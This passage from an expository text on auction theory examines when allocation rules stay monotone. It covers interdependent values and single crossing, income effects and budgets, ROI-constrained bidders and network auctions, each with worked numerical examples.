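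Bikhchandani and Mishra prove that if every option on the list leaves at most one unit to chance, a buyer with diminishing marginal values never pays less when those values rise. The example breaks this condition because its first option makes both units uncertain. More generally, they compare options by the chance of getting a first unit, the sum of the chances for the first two, and so on. An option costs at least as much as another if none of its sums is lower. So payments can't fall if every rise in values that gives the buyer a better chance of some unit lowers none of these sums.

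For two units, they show that an optimal mechanism meets the condition if values can be as low as zero and their density $f$ satisfies $3f(v) + v \cdot \nabla f(v) \ge 0$, so that the density doesn't fall too steeply. A uniform distribution satisfies this inequality. Under these conditions, the maximum revenue can't fall when the distribution shifts towards higher values.

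## Bidders outside the standard model

The standard model assumes that bidders know what the units are worth to them, that paying for one unit doesn't change what the next is worth, and that everyone who might bid is already taking part. If any of these assumptions fails, a rise in one bidder's value can affect the allocation in new ways.

### When one bidder's information changes its rivals' values

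Suppose bidder 1 values a single unit at $6 + s$ and bidder 2 values it at $4 + 2s$, where $s$ measures the unit's quality and only bidder 1 knows $s$.

| Quality $s$ | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Efficient winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Bidder 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | Bidder 2 |

The two values are equal when $s$ is 2. As $s$ rises from 1 to 3, the unit becomes worth more to bidder 1, but an efficient seller moves it from bidder 1 to bidder 2. This breaks own monotonicity, so no payments can make the rule truthful. Bidder 1 would report $s$ honestly only if winning cost at most 7 when $s$ is 1 and at least 9 when $s$ is 3.

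Economists call $s$ a *signal* and say that the values are *interdependent*. In Milgrom and Weber's 1982 model, every bidder has a signal, and each bidder's value can depend on all the signals. The seller asks for the signals and calculates the values from them. Reporting honestly can no longer be best whatever the others report, because an honest bidder may win at a price above its true value if a rival has lied. Economists usually require instead that honesty be best whatever the others' signals are, provided the others report them honestly.

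Myerson's theorem still holds for a single unit under this weaker requirement. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) explains that suitable payments exist exactly when a bidder's chance of winning never falls as its own signal rises. This version assumes that a higher signal means a higher value. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) drops that assumption. It holds the rivals' signals fixed, ranks a bidder's possible signals by the value each gives that bidder, and requires that the bidder's chance of winning never falls as this value rises. The ranking can change with the rivals' signals, since the same information may raise the bidder's value in one case and lower it in another.

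### Single crossing

The efficient rule is monotone in each bidder's own signal if the values satisfy a *single-crossing* condition. A bidder's signal must affect its own value at least as much as it affects any rival's:

$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial s_i} \;\ge\; \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial s_i} \quad \text{for every } j \ne i.$$

Under this condition, a bidder with the highest value still has the highest value when its signal rises. The opening example violates the condition because raising $s$ by 1 raises bidder 1's value by 1 and bidder 2's by 2.

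Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing*, illustrate single crossing with two firms that want to drill for oil on the same land. Oil sells for 4 a unit, and only firm 1 has tested how many units, $s$, are in the ground. If the extraction cost per unit is 1 for firm 1 and 2 for firm 2, the land is worth $3s$ to firm 1 and $2s$ to firm 2, so single crossing holds. In a version by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, firm 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 2 per unit, while firm 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit. The land is then worth $2s - 1$ to firm 1 and $3s - 2$ to firm 2, so single crossing fails. Firm 1 should drill if the field is small and firm 2 if it is large, so an efficient seller would deny firm 1 the land if it reported a large field.

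Even with single crossing, charging the winner the other bidder's value can give the winner a reason to underreport its signal. Suppose bidder 1 has signal $s$ and values the unit at $3 + 2s$, while bidder 2 values it at $6 + s$, so bidder 1 should win when $s$ is above 3. If $s$ is 5, the unit is worth 13 to bidder 1 and 11 to bidder 2. If the price equals bidder 2's value, bidder 1 could report 3.5 instead of 5, still win, and pay 9.5 instead of 11. The seller should charge 9, the unit's value to bidder 1 at $s = 3$, the lowest signal with which it could win, because bidder 1's report doesn't change that price.

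Single crossing doesn't protect rival monotonicity once there are three bidders. Perry and Reny (1999), in *An Ex-Post Efficient Auction*, give an example, also from Dasgupta and Maskin, in which the bidders have signals $x$, $y$ and $z$ and value a single unit at

$$v_1 = 3x + y + 2z, \qquad v_2 = 2x + 3y + z, \qquad v_3 = 3z.$$

Each signal has its largest effect on the value of the bidder who holds it. Let $x$ and $y$ both be 0.5.

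| Bidder 3's signal $z$ | Value to bidder 1 | Value to bidder 2 | Value to bidder 3 | Efficient winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.2 | Bidder 2 |
| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.8 | Bidder 1 |

When bidder 3's signal rises, the unit moves from bidder 2 to bidder 1, and bidder 3 gets nothing in either case. With private values, a rise in one bidder's signal never moves a single unit between two other bidders under an efficient allocation, except when there are ties. Single crossing allows it here because the condition compares bidder 3's value with each rival's but does not restrict how bidder 3's signal changes the rivals' values relative to each other.

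### Several units with interdependent values

Perry and Reny extend single crossing to $K$ identical units. Each bidder has one signal. A bidder's marginal values diminish with each additional unit, and none of them falls when any bidder's signal rises. Their condition requires that if bidder $i$'s $k$-th unit is worth more than bidder $j$'s $l$-th, this remains true when $i$'s signal rises or $j$'s falls. When a bidder's signal rises, its marginal values therefore never drop in rank against its rivals', so the efficient rule satisfies own monotonicity.

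With two bidders, Vickrey's sealed auction still has an efficient equilibrium, although neither bidder knows its own values. Suppose there is one unit, worth $2x + y$ to bidder 1 and $x + 2y$ to bidder 2. Bidder 1 knows only its own signal, $x$, and bids $3x$, which is what the unit would be worth to it if $y = x$ and the two bidders therefore valued the unit equally. Bidder 2 knows only $y$ and bids $3y$ for the same reason. If $x$ is 0.6 and $y$ is 0.4, the bids are 1.8 and 1.2, and bidder 1 pays 1.2 for a unit worth 1.6 to it. To win, bidder 2 would have had to pay 1.8 for a unit worth 1.4 to it. Neither would want to change its bid even after learning the other's signal.

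For more units, Perry and Reny divide the auction into separate contests, each of which works like the sale of a single unit. In the first contest, either bidder 1 wins its first unit or bidder 2 wins its last. In the second, either bidder 1 wins its second unit or bidder 2 wins its second-to-last, and so on.

This approach fails with three bidders. In the table above, bidders 1 and 2 bid without knowing $z$, so their bids can't make the unit change hands when $z$ passes 0.5. Perry and Reny therefore add a round of bidding. Bidders first report their signals, and the auctioneer announces them. Each bidder then submits a separate bid against each rival for each pair of units that might be at stake between them. The auctioneer hands out the units one at a time, each to a bidder whose bid against each rival for its next unit is at least as high as that rival's opposing bid.

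This auction has an efficient equilibrium in which no bidder regrets its bids after learning all the signals. The auctioneer doesn't need to know how signals translate into values, because the first round only informs the bidders. With private values, the auction effectively reduces to Vickrey's. Ausubel's ascending auction, by contrast, guarantees efficiency with interdependent values only under further restrictions. According to Perry and Reny, bidders must be alike before they receive their signals, their signals must tend to be high together, and each bidder's marginal values must be equal up to a fixed capacity.

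Complements can make monotonicity fail even when single crossing holds between the bidders' values for the quantities they want. Suppose there are two units. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at $5 + s$, while bidders 2 and 3 want one unit each and value it at $2 + s$. Only bidder 1 knows $s$. If $s$ is 0, the pair is worth 5 to bidder 1 and the two units are worth 4 to the others, so an efficient seller gives bidder 1 the pair. If $s$ is 2, these totals are 7 and 8, so the seller gives the units to bidders 2 and 3 instead.

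Eden and colleagues (2019) report that single crossing is not enough for an efficient truthful auction when there are arbitrary limits on which bidders can win together. With $n$ bidders, no deterministic truthful auction can then guarantee more than $1/(n-1)$ of the best total value. *Private Interdependent Valuations* (2021) notes that single crossing does make efficient truthful auctions possible under matroid constraints, which include the case of $K$ units for bidders who want one each.

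### More than one signal per bidder

Efficiency can also fail when a bidder has two signals, even if each satisfies single crossing. Suppose bidder 1 knows its taste for the unit, $a$, and the unit's quality, $b$. The unit is worth $a + b$ to bidder 1 and $2 + b$ to bidder 2, so bidder 1 should win exactly when $a$ is above 2. It should win when $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, where it values the unit at 4, but lose when $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, where it values the unit at 5. No price can make it buy in the first case and decline in the second. Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that efficiency is impossible in nearly all cases with several signals per bidder.

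Bikhchandani and colleagues study bidders who each have one signal per unit, where the bidders' signals for the $k$-th unit affect only their marginal values for a $k$-th unit. They prove that payments can make honesty best for each bidder, given that the others are honest, exactly when the allocation rule is weakly monotone. Weak monotonicity must hold for every possible set of rivals' signals, using the marginal values that follow from those signals.

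Their proof doesn't need single crossing. It assumes that a bidder's own signal raises its marginal value continuously, but a rival's signal may raise that value, lower it or leave it unchanged. With the rivals' signals fixed, a bidder's own signals can still move each of its marginal values through a range independently of its other marginal values. The private-values theorem applies within those ranges. Without single crossing, the efficient rule may violate weak monotonicity, as in the opening example, where bidder 1 wins when the unit is worth 7 to it and loses when the unit is worth 9.

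### Approximate efficiency without single crossing

A seller who can't be fully efficient may still get close. If $s$ in the opening example can range from 0 to 4, always choosing bidder 1 achieves at least five sixths of the best value. Choosing bidder 1 with probability two thirds, whatever it reports, achieves at least eight ninths. No truthful rule can guarantee more than eight ninths, because bidder 1's chance of winning can't be lower at $s = 4$ than at $s = 0$.

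In general, there may be no useful guarantee on total value. Eden and colleagues' 2018 paper gives an example with one unit in which only bidder A has a signal, which is either 0 or 1. A values the unit at 1 and B values it at 0 if the signal is 0, but these values rise to 2 and a huge number $H$ if the signal is 1. If A loses with signal 0, the total value is 0 instead of 1. If A wins with signal 0, monotonicity requires that A also win with signal 1, which makes the total value 2 instead of the $H$ from giving the unit to B.

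Lotteries don't always help much either. Suppose there are $n$ bidders, and each values the unit at about 1 if all the other bidders' signals are high and at almost nothing otherwise. When every signal is high, some bidder wins with probability at most $1/n$. If that bidder's signal becomes low, its chance of winning can't rise, although it is now the only bidder with a high value. The seller therefore can't guarantee much more than $1/n$ of the best value, and choosing a bidder at random already guarantees $1/n$.

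The 2018 paper relaxes single crossing by allowing a bidder's signal to affect rivals' values up to $c$ times as much as the bidder's own value. With two bidders, a deterministic truthful auction can guarantee $1/c$ of the best value. In Dasgupta and Maskin's version of the oil example, $c$ is 1.5, so the guarantee is two thirds. With $n$ bidders, the paper's deterministic auction guarantees $1/((n-1)c)$. Considering the bidders in a random order improves this to $1/(2c)$ if values are less sensitive to any one signal when the signals are higher.

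A similar restriction on how signals combine gives a guarantee without any limit on $c$. Values are *submodular over signals* if a rise in one signal adds less to the value when the other signals are higher. For such values, the mechanism in the 2019 paper randomly divides bidders into certain losers and potential winners. It estimates each potential winner's value from that bidder's own signal and the losers' signals, treating all other signals as zero, and then runs a Vickrey auction with these estimates. A potential winner's report can't change another potential winner's estimate, and the certain losers have nothing to gain by lying.

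On average, this estimate is at least half of the bidder's true value. Since each bidder has an even chance of being a potential winner, the auction achieves at least a quarter of the best total value. This guarantee holds for identical units when each bidder wants a known quantity. It also holds for any other limits on who can win together, provided that any subset of a group that can win together can also win together.

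For one unit, later work has improved the factor. Loiseau and colleagues put the best possible factor for submodular values between 2 and 3.315. They put it at exactly 2 if there are two bidders or every signal has only two possible levels. *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations* (2022) notes that an auction that achieves a factor of 2 in a special case also works under matroid constraints.

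When contractors bid for a job, a lottery may give no guarantee. If the job costs one contractor 1 and the other 10, choosing by coin toss costs 5.5 on average, and this average grows without limit as the 10 increases, while the lowest cost stays at 1. Loiseau and colleagues also show that the best lottery for a given table of values can be found in time polynomial in the size of the table. Finding the best deterministic rule is NP-hard with as few as four bidders, even when some truthful rule always picks the best bidder.

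### When a payment changes what the next unit is worth

So far a bidder's utility has been its value minus its payment, so the amount it is willing to pay for a second unit doesn't depend on what it paid for the first. If a bidder has limited cash, or if borrowing gets more expensive the more it borrows, paying more for the first unit leaves it willing to pay less for the second. Economists call this a positive *income effect*.

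Suppose Ann would pay 100 for a first unit and, after paying $x$ for it, $60 - x/4$ for a second. She would then pay 50 for the second unit if the first cost her 40, but only 40 if the first cost her 80. In Vickrey's auction her rivals' bids determine $x$, so her demand for a second unit depends on their bids even though her preferences are private. Baisa (2020), in *Efficient multiunit auctions for normal goods*, points out this link between income effects and interdependent values.

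Rival monotonicity can fail when the amount a bidder would pay for a second unit depends on what she paid for the first, even if every bidder would pay less for each further unit. Suppose there are two units, Bo would pay 49 for a first unit and Cy 40, and neither would pay much for a second. Ann's first unit displaces Cy's bid, so she pays 40 for it. She would then pay 50 for the second, which is more than Bo's 49, so she gets both. If Cy's bid rises to 47, Ann pays 47 for her first unit and would pay only 48.25 for the second, so Bo gets it. Cy's higher bid therefore moves a unit from Ann to Bo, while Cy still gets nothing.

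Baisa proves that this conflict is unavoidable when there are three or more bidders, nobody loses by taking part, and the seller never pays bidders. Under these conditions, no truthful and efficient auction can ensure that a bidder never loses units when its own demand rises and its rivals' demands fall. An outcome is efficient here if no change could make some bidder better off without hurting another or reducing revenue. With two units for sale, the seller can restore monotonicity by paying Ann a subsidy that grows with Cy's bid, which keeps her demand for a second unit steady. But with enough bidders, the subsidies exceed the seller's income.

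Efficient truthful auctions exist in some cases where one private number determines a bidder's whole demand and a higher number means higher demand. Baisa proves this for two bidders and any number of units, and for two units and any number of bidders with the same set of possible preferences. The usual method of finding the efficient allocation first and then the payments doesn't work here, because each depends on the other.

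For two bidders, Baisa starts with any set of cut-offs, the lowest reports that win a first unit, a second and so on. These cut-offs imply prices, the prices determine what each bidder would pay for further units, and those amounts give new cut-offs. A set of cut-offs that this procedure leaves unchanged defines an efficient truthful auction. Baisa proves that such a set exists, relying on the fact that a bidder's cut-offs never fall when its rival's report rises. With three or more bidders, cut-offs no longer have this property, so the proof doesn't extend to that case.

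Adding a second private number makes efficiency impossible even with two bidders and two units. Suppose each bidder privately knows what it would pay for a first unit and whether its demand is steep or flat. A bidder with flat demand would pay relatively more for a second unit. Ann should win a first unit when she would pay more for it than Bo would pay for his second, so her steepness shouldn't matter. But if she reports flat demand, Bo has to pay more for his first unit and would then pay less for a second, which makes it easier for Ann to win her first. Baisa shows that this contradiction rules out every efficient truthful auction in which nobody loses by taking part and the seller doesn't lose money.

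Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2025), in *Efficient and strategy-proof multi-unit object allocation problems with money*, start with bidders who have no income effects and whose marginal values diminish only slightly. Vickrey's auction works for these bidders. They then add a single preference that any bidder might have, with diminishing willingness to pay and an income effect, and show that no truthful and efficient rule then exists in which nobody loses by taking part and losers receive no payment. Baisa's impossibility result needs several possible preferences with positive income effects, so neither result implies the other.

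Their result also covers negative income effects, where having less money makes a bidder willing to pay more. For example, low-frequency spectrum travels further and so needs fewer base stations, which makes it more attractive to a mobile operator that is short of cash. If instead every possible preference has non-decreasing marginal values, efficiency is possible despite income effects, because one bidder typically gets all the units. Shinozaki and colleagues show that adding just one preference with diminishing marginal values and an income effect makes efficiency impossible here too.

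A strict budget has a similar effect. For bidders who value every unit equally, Baisa cites a 2012 result by Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Nisan that Ausubel's auction is efficient if the seller knows the budgets, but that no truthful auction is efficient if the budgets are private. Baisa argues that how many private numbers describe each bidder matters more than whether budgets are public, since an efficient truthful auction can exist when one private number determines both a bidder's values and its budget.

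### When bidders require a minimum return

Advertisers often limit their payments differently, by requiring a minimum return on what they spend. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, study the sale of one item to bidders who each privately know their value $v$ and required return $r$. A bidder will pay at most $c = v/r$ for the item, or at most $c$ times its chance of winning if the seller uses a lottery. For example, a bidder who values the item at 100 and requires a fourfold return will pay at most 25.

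A bidder with a higher value can win less often. At a price of 30, a bidder who values the item at 60 and requires value of at least 1.5 times its payment can pay up to 40, so it buys the item. A bidder who values the item at 100 but can pay at most 25 does not buy it.

Zhuang and colleagues replace own monotonicity with conditions on the value and the cap. Let $q$ be a bidder's payment divided by its chance of winning. In a truthful auction, if a bidder with a higher value can afford another type's $q$, its chance of winning must be at least as high as that type's. If it can't, its chance must be strictly lower. So a bidder whose value rises while its cap doesn't fall never has a lower chance of winning. When the required return is fixed, a higher value also raises the cap, so the familiar form of own monotonicity still holds.

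The allocation again determines the payments. Write $x(v,c)$ for the chance of winning of a bidder with value $v$ and cap $c$. If this bidder reports honestly, its utility must be

$$U(v,c) = \int_0^{c} x(t,t)\,dt + \int_{c}^{v} x(t,c)\,dt,$$

and its payment is $v\,x(v,c)$ minus this utility. For a bidder with $c = v$, this is Myerson's formula. Unlike in Myerson's setting, however, the formula can produce a payment that a bidder won't accept because its return would be too low. Zhuang and colleagues prove that an auction is truthful exactly when it meets the condition on affordable outcomes, uses these payments and never charges a bidder more than its cap allows.

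Without lotteries, essentially only the cap matters. A bidder faces a single price for the item and buys it if the price is below its cap, whatever its value. If the distributions of caps are regular enough that ironing isn't needed, a seller can therefore get close to the highest revenue possible without lotteries by applying Myerson's optimal auction to the caps, with slightly higher thresholds and prices.

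### When bidders choose whom to invite

In a network auction, where new bidders join only by invitation, each bidder reports a bid and a list of contacts to invite. Inviting more contacts usually increases competition, so bidders need an incentive to do it.

Guo and colleagues report that the two earliest designs for selling several units, from 2018 and 2020, fail to be truthful on the same example. In the 2020 design, the seller considers bidders in order of their distance from the seller. Each bidder gets a unit if its bid meets a threshold set by the number of units left and the other bids, excluding those of earlier winners and of anyone who couldn't have joined without that bidder.

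In the earlier three-unit example, bidder D can win only by not inviting its neighbour, H, because the invitation changes which of D's rivals win. If H joins, its bid raises the threshold for A, who is near the front of the queue, from 4 to 5. A then loses, and F and C take the last two units before the seller gets to D. If D doesn't invite H, A wins. This leaves fewer units for F and C, which raises their thresholds, and both lose. D then gets the last unit and gains 1.

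*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists both designs as failures and cites a proof that no network auction can always be truthful, efficient and free of losses for the seller.

Guo and colleagues propose two monotonicity conditions, for bidders who each want one unit or a known bundle. A bid can only move up or down, but there are two ways to treat invitations:

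| Condition | A winner must still win if it | What a winner pays | What a loser receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation-depressed monotonicity | Bids more or invites fewer contacts | The lowest winning bid if it had invited nobody | The amount by which its invitations raised its lowest winning bid |
| Invitation-promoted monotonicity | Bids more or invites more contacts | The lowest winning bid given its invitations | Nothing |

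Every allocation rule that meets either condition provably has truthful payments. For a given rule, the payments in the table raise the most revenue possible without making any bidder lose by taking part.

The efficient rule satisfies invitation-depressed monotonicity, because extra competitors can only make it harder for the bidder who invited them to win. Suppose a bidder would need to bid 40 to win if it invited nobody and 55 if it invited all its contacts. If it values a unit at 50, it gains 10 by inviting nobody and winning, or receives 15 by inviting everyone and losing. If it values a unit at 60, it wins and pays 40 either way. Inviting everyone is never worse for the bidder, but the payments to losers can exceed what the winners pay.

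Under invitation-promoted monotonicity, inviting others improves a bidder's own chances of winning, so the seller doesn't have to pay for invitations and never loses money. But in some networks, no rule that meets this condition is efficient. Guo and colleagues repair the 2020 design by changing its thresholds so that it meets the condition and charging winners their critical values.
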